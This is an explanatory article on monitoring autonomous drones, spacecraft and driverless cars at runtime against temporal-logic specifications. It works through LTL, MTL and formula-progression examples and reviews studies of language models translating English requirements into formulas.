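# Execution monitoring of autonomous systems with temporal-logic specifications

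## Why an autonomous system has to be monitored while it runs

Execution monitoring means checking what a drone, robot or driverless car does against rules fixed in advance, while the system runs. An execution monitor is a program or circuit that runs beside the system, reads its states and reports whether a rule holds. Engineers often write the rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about order and time. A rule may set a bound, such as "speed is always below 50", or a deadline for reaching some altitude after takeoff. Because the rules are formal, software can generate the monitor from them. The field of runtime verification studies how to generate monitors and use them to check single executions.

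Two possible failures of a cargo drone show why it has to be monitored in flight. *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, 2009) describes work with a modified Yamaha helicopter and a scenario in which unmanned aircraft bring food and medicine to people injured in a disaster. An aircraft might drop its box on the way, or its load might be too heavy for it to gain enough height after takeoff. Dropping the box violates a safety constraint, the paper's term for a condition that has to stay true throughout. Once the box is attached, it must stay attached until the aircraft reaches its destination. A monitor that received a reading of "not attached" before the aircraft arrived could report the violation at once. The overloaded aircraft violates a progress constraint, which requires something to happen within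 a certain time, even though each reading may look normal on its own.

Suppose that a drone must reach an altitude of at least 600 ft within five minutes of every takeoff command. An operator orders it to take off, and its altitude at minutes 0 to 5 is 0, 60, 150, 260, 380 and 490 ft. The values that the monitor needs at one moment make up a state, and the time-ordered sequence of states from one execution is a trace. The takeoff rule is a specification, a property that the system should satisfy, written in a formal language. After each state the monitor gives a verdict of true, false or not yet known. From minute 0 to minute 4 the verdict is "not yet known", since even at 380 ft the drone might still reach 600 ft in time. At minute 5 the verdict becomes "false", because the drone is still climbing but has reached only 490 ft by the deadline.

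### What testing and verification leave open

Engineers do much of their checking before a system flies. In *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schirmer (2025) places the available methods on a spectrum, with testing at the low-effort end. A test runs the system through a chosen scenario, so passing doesn't guarantee that the system will work in untested scenarios.

NASA had this problem in May 1999 with Remote Agent, a program that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe without step-by-step commands from Earth. Muscettola, a member of the experiment team, told the journalist McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing the bug that later occurred in space. The bug was a timing error between two parts of the program that were exchanging information. SpaceDaily reported that the first sign of it was Remote Agent's failure to command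 the ion engine to shut down as expected. The component that issued commands had stopped, while other parts of the software kept running. The team on the ground noticed because it knew which command was due. The requirement that a command be issued when due is again a progress constraint, which an onboard monitor could have checked.

Formal verification stands at the other end of the spectrum. Engineers build a mathematical model M of the system, write the specification φ in a formal language, and prove that every run of the model satisfies it:

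for all σ ∈ runs(M): σ ⊨ φ

Here σ is a trace, and σ ⊨ φ means that the trace satisfies the specification φ. A proof of this kind covers cases that no tester would think of. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues applied SPIN, a program that searches the possible behaviours of a model, to part of Remote Agent early in its development. They found five concurrency errors, which are faults in the way parallel processes interact, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. The team had to do a great deal of manual modelling to simplify the prototype's code and translate it into SPIN's input language. Remote Agent later halted in flight, 96 million kilometres from Earth, because a different part of the system contained an error identical to one of these five.

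Verification also scales poorly, Schirmer notes, when a model has to include the continuous motion of a machine and its surroundings. And the proof applies only to the model M. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* that a system proven correct under its design assumptions may still fail when the environment departs from them. For example, a proof that the drone reaches 600 ft in five minutes might assume a load of at most ten kilograms. If the drone carries fifteen, it can fail to reach that height in time even though the proof is still valid.

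Learned components widen the gap. Engineers can define a route search or a conventional feedback controller explicitly, so they can prove properties of it. However, Schirmer observes that such algorithms extract too little information from a scene to find a safe spot on a doorstep for a parcel. Models trained on camera images are better at this, but they typically come with few or no formal guarantees.

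Careful planning does not remove the need for monitoring. Doherty and his co-authors describe classical planning software as assuming that only the system carrying out the plan changes the world, and that the information it starts from is accurate. Both assumptions are often false. Other agents move things, and actions sometimes fail to have their modelled effects, even when the model was built with great care.

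Runtime verification checks whether σ ⊨ φ for the one trace σ that the real system is producing, rather than for all possible runs. This basic check needs no model of the drone or the weather, because the real drone flying in the real weather produces the trace. The specification is still as exact as one used in a proof. However, a verdict on one flight proves nothing about later flights, and a monitor that only checks what has happened cannot report a fault before it appears in the trace. Most of the monitor's value therefore comes from running it in service, after the tests and proofs are finished. Schirmer treats the monitor as an integral part of the operational system, arguing that nobody should consider any system 100% safe.

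### The surroundings as well as the machine

Some failures of autonomous systems start with events in their surroundings. On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The company had already made corrections after similar incidents in May, but according to the department its cars kept entering construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company has since recalled all 4,488 of its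 driverless vehicles because of how they handled closed freeway lanes and because some did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

Waymo's overall record is good. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, it reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than for comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such totals are hard to interpret because the software and vehicles keep changing. An average over millions of miles is also weak evidence of how a car will handle a rare arrangement of cones on one stretch of road. Because a closure changes the road rather than the car, a monitor that read only speed, steering and brake pressure might not have detected a problem.

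To check a rule against entering closed lanes, a monitor would need data in every state on whether the lane ahead is closed. The car's own perception would normally supply that data. If perception misses the closure, a monitor that depends on it misses the closure too, so there is no basis for saying that a temporal-logic monitor would have kept these cars out.

The same dependence can bring down an aircraft. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones cut power to their propellers in mid-air during test flights, one at 217 ft and the other, four minutes later, at 183 ft. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had indicated that the drones were on the ground. The official probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*,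 is an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. A monitor checking the rule "never cut power while airborne" would have detected no violation if it took its altitude from the same lidar. A rule that compared the lidar with an independent measure of height might have revealed the error, but the MK30 lacked a backup sensor that the previous model had carried.

### From sensor to verdict to response

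To get data to the monitor, engineers can run extra wires from the sensors or add code that publishes the values used in the specification. Schirmer writes that, ideally, those values already travel over a shared data line inside the vehicle, where the monitor can read them. The monitor can run on the vehicle's own computer, which gives it direct access to internal data and a common clock. If it runs on separate hardware, a crash in the monitor cannot bring down the vehicle's software, or vice versa, but the monitor has access to less data and is harder to synchronise.

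Next, the system has to turn the readings into states. The readings arrive at different times, some late, and in a team of aircraft they may come from several machines. Doherty and his co-authors therefore built their states with a separate software layer called DyKnow, which estimates the state as it was some number of milliseconds ago. A longer wait makes the state more accurate because more readings have time to arrive, but it delays the detection of any violation by the same amount.

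The monitor updates its verdict with each new state and passes it back to the system, which must respond. The response may be only a warning. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that gave alerts before dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. A verdict can also trigger a new plan or move a control surface to a preset position. Sarwar and colleagues reserve the term runtime enforcement for designs that go further and delay, suppress or insert commands to prevent the violation.

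A specification cannot make a system comply with it. For example, Doherty and his co-authors give a rule that the winch must not be lowered while the helicopter is moving. The control software is responsible for keeping the winch up, and the monitor is there to detect when the software has failed to do so.

The monitoring described so far is online, meaning that it takes place during the run. Offline monitoring applies the same specification to a recorded log afterwards, which suits debugging and the analysis of simulations. With the whole takeoff trace available, a program can go straight to minute 5, read 490 ft and report the violation. It can also read the log repeatedly and in either direction. During the flight, a monitor at minute 2 has only the readings 0, 60 and 150, and must finish processing them before the next one arrives. Computing power is also limited. The computer that ran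 the high-level functions on the Linköping helicopter had a 1.4 GHz processor and 1 GB of memory, and there might be many formulas to check at once. A monitor in flight therefore needs a method that works state by state, whereas a program checking a log can apply the definition of the formula directly.

### Why the rules are explicit

A planner already predicts how the world should look after each action, but some differences between prediction and measurement are too small to justify an alarm. If the predicted altitude is 5 m and the measured altitude is 4.984 m, the 16 mm difference is no reason to abort a mission. Doherty and his co-authors therefore rejected raising an alarm at every difference as a general method.

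A tolerance would resolve the objection about the 16 mm, but not the others. Some facts are expensive or difficult to sense, and a system that checked every prediction would have to keep sensing all of these facts. The number of predictions also grows with the detail of the planner's model, so a better model would produce more alarms about things that don't affect success. In the takeoff example, a drone that climbs slowly at first and then quickly may differ from its predicted altitude at every minute and still reach 600 ft in time.

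Doherty and his co-authors hold that a human is best at deciding which predictions matter and whether checking them justifies the sensing required. In their system, people write most of the conditions as explicit formulas, although software can derive many others from the planner's action descriptions. An explicit rule also specifies how much deviation is acceptable. The takeoff rule, for example, fixes only the height and the deadline, leaving the shape of the climb open. But a monitor checks only what its rules cover, so if nobody thought to write a rule about the cargo, the drone can drop its box without the monitor reporting a violation.

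### Origins

In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic as a way to reason about programs, and for two decades it was used mainly in proofs about models. Around 2000 several groups began using it to check single executions instead. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Klaus Havelund, who had worked on the analysis of Remote Agent, and Grigore Roșu built a tool that tested runs of Java programs against temporal formulas. This approach took the name runtime verification from a workshop in 2001. According to *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026), Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart later systematised the field as a complement to model checking (the kind of automated verification that SPIN performs) for systems too complex to verify fully before deployment.

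Robotics researchers also came to execution monitoring, starting from planning. The Linköping group's planner already used temporal formulas to reject bad plans during its search. For example, a formula might require a drone to start towards a destination within 30 seconds of taking off, since otherwise it wastes fuel it could have saved by waiting on the ground. The group then applied formulas in the same logic to measured states instead of predicted ones. This required a notation that could relate one state to later ones and set time limits in seconds, while still letting a small onboard computer check each state as it arrived.

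## Writing requirements as temporal-logic formulas

The smallest parts of a temporal-logic formula are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false in a single state, such as "speed is below 50" or "altitude is at least 600 ft". Ordinary logic combines them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), which is enough to describe one moment of a flight. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds four operators that relate a moment to later ones. For a trace σ with states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, σ, i ⊨ φ means that the formula φ holds at position i. The operators have these meanings:

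- **Next:** σ, i ⊨ ○φ if φ holds at position i + 1.
- **Eventually:** σ, i ⊨ ◇φ if φ holds at some position j ≥ i.
- **Always:** σ, i ⊨ □φ if φ holds at every position j ≥ i.
- **Until:** σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. The definitions are for infinite traces, but a monitor has only the part recorded so far.

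The speed rule can be written as □(speed < 50), where □ means "at every position" and speed < 50 is an atomic proposition. A run with speeds 42, 47, 51 and 48 violates the rule at the third position, and slowing down afterwards doesn't undo the violation.

"Until" takes more care, because φ U ψ also requires ψ to happen at some point. Schirmer uses it to put waypoints in order. An aircraft has to fly to waypoint G, reaching first A and then B:

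(¬atB U atA) ∧ (¬atG U atB) ∧ ◇atG

The aircraft must not be at B until it has reached A, must not be at G until it has reached B, and must eventually reach G.

### Deadlines

In plain LTL, the nearest thing to the takeoff rule is □(cmd = takeoff → ◇(alt ≥ 600)). This formula has no deadline, so a drone that took an hour to reach 600 ft would satisfy it. Metric temporal logic (MTL) puts time limits on the operators. Doherty and colleagues define their timed operators in the same way:

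- ◇[a,b] φ holds at time t if φ holds in some state between times t + a and t + b.
- □[a,b] φ holds at time t if φ holds in every state between those times.
- φ U[a,b] ψ holds at time t if ψ holds in some state between those times, and φ holds in every state from t until then.

The limits count from the moment at which the formula applies, not from the start of the flight. With time in minutes, the takeoff rule becomes:

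□(cmd = takeoff → ◇[0,5] (alt ≥ 600))

In words, at every moment (□), if the command is "takeoff" (cmd = takeoff →), then at some moment within the next five minutes (◇[0,5]) the altitude is at least 600 ft. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, gives the same formula with a limit of 40 seconds for a real unmanned aircraft, NASA's SwiftUAS.

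Evaluating the part inside the □ at each minute of the takeoff trace gives the last column of this table:

| Minute | Altitude (ft) | cmd = takeoff | alt ≥ 600 | cmd = takeoff → ◇[0,5] (alt ≥ 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | true | false | **false** |
| 1 | 60 | false | false | true |
| 2 | 150 | false | false | true |
| 3 | 260 | false | false | true |
| 4 | 380 | false | false | true |
| 5 | 490 | false | false | true |

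At minute 0 the command is present, so at least one of the six readings has to be 600 ft or higher. The highest is 490 ft, so the implication is false at that minute. The other rows have no command, so the implication is true there, because an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true. The □ requires the implication to be true in every row, so the trace violates the rule.

A drone that never receives a takeoff command satisfies the rule for the same reason. That is the intended result here, but an implication whose condition is never true can also hide a mistake. Replacing → with ∧ would be worse, because the formula would then require a takeoff command at every moment of the flight.

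Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann (2014) monitor rules of this kind but leave out the outer □, which would give one verdict for the whole flight. Their monitors instead output a verdict at every time step, equivalent to the last column of the table, so an operator can tell which takeoff command the drone failed to carry out.

Mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL) is a form of MTL in which time advances in whole steps and every interval is finite, to match missions of finite length. Strictly speaking, the outer □ then needs a limit too, such as □[0,120] for a two-hour mission. MLTL can express nothing that LTL could not express with enough "next" operators. If p stands for "altitude is at least 600 ft" and there is one state per minute, ◇[0,5] p is the same as

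p ∨ ○(p ∨ ○(p ∨ ○(p ∨ ○(p ∨ ○p))))

With one state per second, the same deadline would take 300 nested operators, so the benefit is a shorter rule that engineers can read more easily.

Signal temporal logic (STL) instead changes the atomic propositions so that they contain the real-valued signal itself, as in ◇[0,5] (alt(t) − 600 ≥ 0), where t can be any instant in the interval. In the other three logics, an earlier step compares the altitude with 600 and passes on only "true" or "false". Because STL keeps the signal's value, a monitor can also compute a robustness value, the margin by which the trace satisfies or violates the rule.

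### Rules for a working helicopter

The rules that Doherty and colleagues wrote for their helicopter show what these operators can do in combination. Their formulas begin with "for every aircraft", omitted here for readability. The winch rule is a condition on single states:

□(speed > s_min → winch ≤ w_min)

Here winch is the length of cable let out. The designers chose a nonzero speed threshold s_min, below which the aircraft counts as still, because a hovering helicopter drifts a little and its speed sensor is noisy. They also chose a length w_min, above which the winch counts as lowered.

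Some limits allow brief exceptions. An aircraft may have a maximum continuous power M, which it can exceed by a factor f for at most τ units of time, provided that a period of normal use of at least τ′ follows:

□(power > M → (power < f·M) U[0,τ] □[0,τ′] (power ≤ M))

The last part of the formula describes a rest period of length τ′ with power at or below M. The "until" requires such a rest to begin within τ and power to stay below the higher ceiling f·M in the meantime. For example, if M is 10 kilowatts, f is 1.5, τ is 20 seconds and τ′ is 60 seconds, a drone that draws 12 kilowatts for 15 seconds and then 9 kilowatts for more than a minute complies. If it returns to 12 kilowatts after resting for only 30 seconds, it violates the rule, even if neither burst is too long by itself.

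Picking up a box combines a deadline with a condition that has to last. The helicopter lifts boxes with an electromagnet, which might catch a box for an instant and lose it again. The formula ◇[0,5000] □[0,1000] attached therefore requires that, within 5,000 milliseconds, a full second begins during which the box stays attached. The designers also wanted the box to remain attached until the aircraft deliberately released it. For that they needed the monitor to have data on the actions in progress as well as on the world. They added execution flags, propositions that are true exactly while the aircraft is carrying out a given action. With exec as the flag for the attaching action and detaching as the flag for the release, the rule is:

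exec U[0,5000] (attached U detaching)

The attaching action must continue until, within 5,000 milliseconds, the box is attached and stays so until the release begins.

The winch rule is a safety constraint, since it must always hold, while the deadline for attaching the box is a progress constraint. The last formula contains one of each. Theorists define safety differently, calling a property a safety property if a finite trace is always enough to show its violation. By that definition the takeoff rule is a safety property too, because nothing after minute 5 can undo the missed deadline. The version without a deadline is a liveness property. A monitor could never report a violation of it, because however long the drone has stayed below 600 ft, it might still reach that height.

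### Formulas that miss the failure

Before they introduced execution flags, Doherty and colleagues tried to express the cargo rule through altitude alone. They supposed that the aircraft always descends below 4 m to pick up or release its load, and always flies well above 7 m in between:

□((attached ∧ altitude ≥ 7) → (attached U altitude ≤ 4))

The formula requires that once the aircraft is at 7 m with a box attached, the box stays attached until the aircraft is down to 4 m. If the box falls off at 5 m on the way up, "attached" is already false when the aircraft reaches 7 m, so the condition that triggers the rule never becomes true and the trace satisfies the formula. The rule also stops applying whenever the aircraft dips below 4 m, even if it descends only to avoid an obstacle. Moving the two altitudes closer together would shrink the range in which a drop goes undetected, but a normal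 release would then be more likely to trigger a false alarm. The monitor also has to test the formula in every state for every combination of aircraft and box, which is wasteful.

The flaw comes from using altitude as a stand-in for what the aircraft is doing. Attaching the rule to the action fixes it. In the Linköping system, the planner adds formulas to individual steps of the plan, with the names of the relevant objects already filled in. A step in which helicopter heli1 picks up box bx7 has a formula about only heli1 and bx7, which the execution system sends to the monitor just before the step begins. With the rule exec U[0,5000] (attached U detaching), the monitor can detect a lost box at any height, and it doesn't check boxes that nobody has picked up.

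Specialists also make simpler mistakes. Schirmer and colleagues formalise the requirement that an emergency landing site always be within one kilometre. Their formula measures distance in metres but uses the interval [0,200], which Schirmer's later thesis gives as [0,1000]. The earlier paper also omits the last part of the waypoint rule, ◇atG, so an aircraft that visited A and B but never flew on to G would have satisfied the formula. Both formulas are grammatically correct, so a tool could have generated a working monitor from either, but the monitor would have checked the wrong requirement.

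### Formulas taken from the plan

One way to avoid such slips is to write fewer formulas by hand. A planner already stores what each action requires and what it should achieve, and software by Doherty and colleagues can generate formulas from this information. In the table, φ is a condition from the planner's model and exec is true while the action runs.

| Information in the plan | Formula | What it requires |
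|---|---|---|
| Precondition | φ | φ holds when the action starts |
| Condition during the action | (exec ∧ φ) U ¬exec | φ holds for as long as the action runs |
| Effect | exec U (¬exec ∧ φ) | φ holds when the action ends |
| Longest duration τ | ◇[0,τ] ¬exec | the action ends within τ |
| Causal link between actions 1 and 2 | exec₁ U (φ U exec₂) | φ lasts from action 1 until action 2 starts |

The simpler formula exec U φ would be too weak to specify an effect, because an aircraft that attached a box and then lost it before the action ended would still satisfy the formula.

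A causal link exists where one action produces a condition that a later action needs. Picking up a box makes "attached" true, and putting it down at the destination requires "attached" to still be true. If the monitor checked only the effect of the pickup and the precondition of the release, it would take several minutes to detect that a box had fallen off early in the flight. The software analyses the whole plan to find the link and produces a rule that covers the time between the two actions. This rule is nearly the same as the one the designers had written by hand for the box.

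The method depends on the planner's model. If an action in between legitimately puts the box down and picks it up again, but the model leaves that out, the monitor will raise a false alarm. If the designers know that such an interruption lasts at most τ, they can weaken the middle of the formula to ◇[0,τ] φ, so that φ only has to hold again within τ.

The software could generate every one of these rules, but the designers chose not to let it. A flag on each precondition, effect and time limit lets a person decide whether to monitor it. Sensing uses resources, and some checks would also require the aircraft to do something special, such as turning to look at an object, which would interfere with its mission.

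### What temporal logic expresses poorly

Schirmer and colleagues arrange monitoring properties in five levels. The lowest three, which come from civil aviation standards, are the item (a single sensor, for example), the system and the aircraft. The top two are the mission and the operation, meaning the limits within which any mission must stay. A requirement that a lidar deliver a measurement every second is an item-level property. A rule that the aircraft must start a safe landing within 30 seconds when an emergency helicopter enters the airspace belongs to the operation level.

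They find four types of property at every level. Of these, LTL and its relatives work well only for temporal properties, which concern order and deadlines.

Statistical properties concern quantities computed from many readings. For example, the average altitude over a second should change by at most five metres from one second to the next. In LTL this becomes □ altitude_varies_at_most_five_meters, which is correct but nearly useless as a specification, because a single proposition hides both the averaging and the threshold. Another program has to compute the average and apply the threshold, and anyone checking the rule has to read that program. The paper instead uses RTLola, a language in which the engineer defines streams of values, such as a running average, and conditions on them. RTLola can compute averages in a fixed amount of memory, but for a median over a time window the monitor would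 have to store every reading in the window.

Parameterized properties apply to objects whose number is not known in advance. If an operator can add waypoints during the flight, each with its own deadline, the monitor needs a separate timer for each one. A formula that begins "for every aircraft" works for a fixed, finite fleet, but this approach cannot cover waypoints added later. RTLola can create a copy of a rule when the operator adds a waypoint and remove that copy when the aircraft reaches the waypoint. Memory use is unbounded unless the engineer limits the number of copies.

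Checking a spatial property, such as whether the landing site is within a kilometre, requires a map as well as a trace. Spatio-Temporal Reach and Escape Logic (STREL) adds operators such as "somewhere within distance d", which are evaluated over a graph of locations.

Schirmer and colleagues conclude that no existing language covers all four types. They add that most of the tools are academic and that few engineers learn such languages during their training. The usual alternative is handwritten code, and they compare the two approaches on one rule: after a command to climb, three successive altimeter readings must be rising at some point within the next second. The MLTL version is one line but relies on an outside program to compare the readings, and the RTLola version is six lines. Their handwritten monitor is 41 lines of pseudocode with a separate timer thread, and it does not quite implement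 the rule. It overwrites its result with each new reading and checks only the latest result at the end of the second, so a drone that climbed at once and then levelled off would set off an alarm even though it had satisfied the rule.

### Translating English with language models

Most requirements are first written in ordinary prose, and *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes translating them into temporal logic by hand as laborious and error-prone. An established remedy is to write them in a restricted form of English. FRET, a requirements tool from NASA, converts sentences in a structured language called FRETish into metric temporal logic. The conversion is reliable, but engineers have to learn the permitted sentence forms and rewrite existing documents to fit them.

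Language models accept requirements in any wording. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), they are now the most common basis for translators and do better than earlier neural networks on shared benchmarks. But they still make many mistakes. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. About a quarter were wrong. The best model, GPT-5.2, was right 83% of the time and the weakest, GPT-5 mini, 63%. Fifteen requirements are a small sample, but judging by hand let the researchers accept any formula with the right meaning and record what was wrong with the others.

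One of the errors is especially bad for monitoring. A requirement permitted manual override of an automatic mode except under two conditions, e and h. GPT-5 mini produced □((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → ○p), where a means that the automatic mode is selected and p that override is permitted. This formula requires override to be permitted when the automatic mode is selected and neither e nor h is true. But when either is true, the left side is false and the formula holds whether or not override is permitted, so a monitor built from it would never report the forbidden case. The missing part is □((e ∨ h) → ¬p). Across all six models, only 17% of the formulas for this requirement were right. In the whole study, Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 formulas that could be true when the system was violating the requirement.

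A much larger test gave a somewhat lower success rate. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 random LTL formulas, put them into English by fixed rules, and had language models paraphrase the results, producing 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% of the sentences back correctly and GPT-5.5 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and some were far more complex than a typical flight rule, with nine nested temporal operators compared with two in the takeoff rule. Faulty paraphrases in the benchmark also caused some of the apparent errors. When the researchers inspected the sentences that every model had failed on and corrected the faulty ones, average scores rose by about ten percentage points.

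A translator must also connect words to the right signals, which abstract sentences about "prop_1" and "prop_2" don't test. When Bayat and colleagues turned their formulas into instructions for a robot moving among coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 48%. *GinSign* (2025) measures this step separately from the arrangement of operators. Lang2LTL, an earlier translator, arranged the operators correctly every time in three test domains, but its accuracy was only 39% to 74% when the propositions were included. GinSign, which matches each phrase to a list of the system's own signals and objects, reached 93% to 98%. For a drone, it therefore helps to give the translator the exact list of available signals rather than let it invent names.

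*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest error rates. With twenty worked examples in its prompt, GPT-5.2 got 48% of STL translations and between 50% and 65% of LTL translations wrong, depending on difficulty. T5, a much smaller model that other researchers had trained for this task, was wrong only about 2% of the time. The gap probably reflects the benchmark's conventions as much as skill in logic. In 114 cases, the benchmark pairs the same English instruction with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator could match them all.

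Requirements written in English are often ambiguous. "Reach 600 ft within five minutes and hold it for two" could set a five-minute limit for the climb alone or for the climb and the hold together. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tested ChatGPT on five sentences with several valid readings. ChatGPT returned 14 formulas, 11 of which matched a valid reading. Most of the errors came from attaching a time limit to the wrong part of the sentence.

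Newer models have since replaced those in these tests, and the error rates may well be lower now, but engineers still need a way to catch wrong formulas. Bayat and colleagues use software that turns each formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm the result. Wang and colleagues score each formula by translating it back and checking whether repeated attempts agree, and they withhold those that score badly. With the limit set so that at most 10% of all requests lead to an accepted but wrong formula, their method accepted about 35% of the STL translations. Up to 29% of the accepted formulas could therefore be wrong, which is too many for a safety monitor without further review.

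Engineers can also check a formula by evaluating it on short traces with an obvious verdict, which requires no skill in logic. For the takeoff rule, they could try the takeoff trace, a copy in which the last reading is 610 ft, and a flight with no takeoff command. For the override requirement, a trace in which e is true and override is permitted would have shown that GPT-5 mini's formula was wrong.

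## Checking a formula by rewriting it as each state arrives

A monitor in flight has no time to reread the trace at every step, so it needs a compact record of what the readings so far have left open. In formula progression, that record is itself a formula. When a state arrives, the monitor rewrites its formula into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy, and can then discard the state. Kabanza and colleagues introduced the technique in the 1990s for planning, and the Linköping group adopted it for monitoring. If Prog(φ, s₀) stands for the rewritten formula, it has to meet one condition:

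φ holds on s₀, s₁, …, sₙ exactly when Prog(φ, s₀) holds on s₁, …, sₙ

The monitor rewrites the result again when s₁ arrives, and so on. If the formula becomes "true" or "false", that is the verdict, and no later state can change it. Otherwise the verdict is "not yet known", and the monitor keeps the formula for the next state.

### The rewriting rules

Each operator has its own rule. For the operators without time limits, the rules are:

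| Formula | Rewritten formula after state s |
|---|---|
| atomic proposition p | true if p holds in s, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬Prog(φ, s) |
| φ ∧ ψ | Prog(φ, s) ∧ Prog(ψ, s), and likewise for ∨ and → |
| ○φ | φ |
| ◇φ | Prog(φ, s) ∨ ◇φ |
| □φ | Prog(φ, s) ∧ □φ |
| φ U ψ | Prog(ψ, s) ∨ (Prog(φ, s) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

The last three rules split a formula into a part about the present and a part about the future. For example, "eventually φ" holds if φ holds now or if "eventually φ" holds from the next state on.

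Timed until needs three cases. Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström, in *Robotics, Temporal Logic and Stream Reasoning*, give them for a monitor that receives one state per time step. Prog(φ U[a,b] ψ, s) is:

- **false**, if b < 0;
- **Prog(ψ, s) ∨ (Prog(φ, s) ∧ (φ U[a−1,b−1] ψ))**, if a ≤ 0 ≤ b;
- **Prog(φ, s) ∧ (φ U[a−1,b−1] ψ)**, if a > 0.

Both limits fall by one at each step because they count from the current state. In the first case, the time window for ψ has closed. In the second, it is open, so either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the wait for ψ continues. In the third, it has not opened, and φ must hold until then. The rules for the other timed operators follow from this one, since ◇[a,b] ψ means the same as true U[a,b] ψ, and □[a,b] ψ the same as ¬◇[a,b] ¬ψ. While the window is open, ◇[a,b] ψ becomes Prog(ψ, s) ∨ ◇[a−1,b−1] ψ. A negative lower limit means the window is already open,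 so the limit can be written as 0.

A monitor that applies the rule literally reports a missed deadline one step late. If ψ is still false at the last permitted moment, the monitor is left with an until formula whose upper limit is −1, which becomes false only when the next state arrives. The monitor can avoid the delay by replacing such a formula with "false" immediately. The MLTL version of the rule has a separate case for the last moment, in which the result is Prog(ψ, s). Kosaian, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked this version by machine in *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL*.

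The two versions also differ before the window opens, because "until" has a slightly different meaning in MLTL. Take (speed < 50) U[2,5] (alt ≥ 600), with time in minutes. In the Linköping group's MTL, the speed has to stay below 50 from minute 0. In MLTL, the speed limit applies only from minute 2, so a drone that reached a speed of 60 at minute 1 would violate the formula in MTL but could still satisfy it in MLTL.

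After each rewriting step, the monitor simplifies the result. It replaces true ∧ α with α, false ∧ α with false, true ∨ α with true, and false ∨ α with α. It also replaces ¬true with false, ¬false with true, false → α with true, and true → α with α.

### The takeoff rule and the speed rule, state by state

Let p stand for "altitude is at least 600 ft" and R for the whole takeoff rule, □(cmd = takeoff → ◇[0,5] p). At minute 0 the command is present and the altitude is 0 ft. The rule for □ keeps a copy of R for later and rewrites the part inside:

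(true → (false ∨ ◇[0,4] p)) ∧ R

This simplifies to ◇[0,4] p ∧ R. The drone now has to reach 600 ft within four minutes of the next reading, and R still applies to any later command. At minute 1 there is no new command, so R comes back unchanged, while p is false at 60 ft and the deadline shrinks again. The full run is:

| Minute | Altitude (ft) | Formula left after the reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
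| 0 | 0 | ◇[0,4] p ∧ R | not yet known |
| 1 | 60 | ◇[0,3] p ∧ R | not yet known |
| 2 | 150 | ◇[0,2] p ∧ R | not yet known |
| 3 | 260 | ◇[0,1] p ∧ R | not yet known |
| 4 | 380 | ◇[0,0] p ∧ R | not yet known |
| 5 | 490 | false | false |

After minute 4, only the next reading can satisfy ◇[0,0] p. That reading is 490 ft, so p is false and the formula becomes false ∧ R, which is false. If the reading had been 610 ft, the formula would have become true ∧ R, which is R. This is the formula the monitor started with, so it would have been ready for another takeoff command.

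The speed rule requires even less bookkeeping. With speeds of 42, 47, 51 and 48, the first reading turns □(speed < 50) into true ∧ □(speed < 50), which simplifies to the original formula, and the second does the same. The third gives false ∧ □(speed < 50), which simplifies to false, so the monitor doesn't need the fourth. A reading of exactly 50 would also have violated the rule. Once a formula becomes false it stays false, so checking the speed after a violation requires restarting the monitor with a fresh copy of the rule.

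### Why a verdict depends on simplification

Simplifying saves memory, but the monitor also needs it to recognise that it has reached a verdict. When Kosaian and colleagues ran their program on □[0,2] p and a trace in which p was true, true and then false, the result was equivalent to

¬(¬true ∨ (¬true ∨ ¬false))

This formula is equivalent to "false", and the six replacements above are enough to reduce it to "false". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives an example where such replacements are not enough, (○a) ∨ (○¬a), which requires that a be either true or false in the next state. The formula is certain to hold even before any state has arrived, but a monitor with only simple replacements has to wait for a state before it can reduce the formula to "true".

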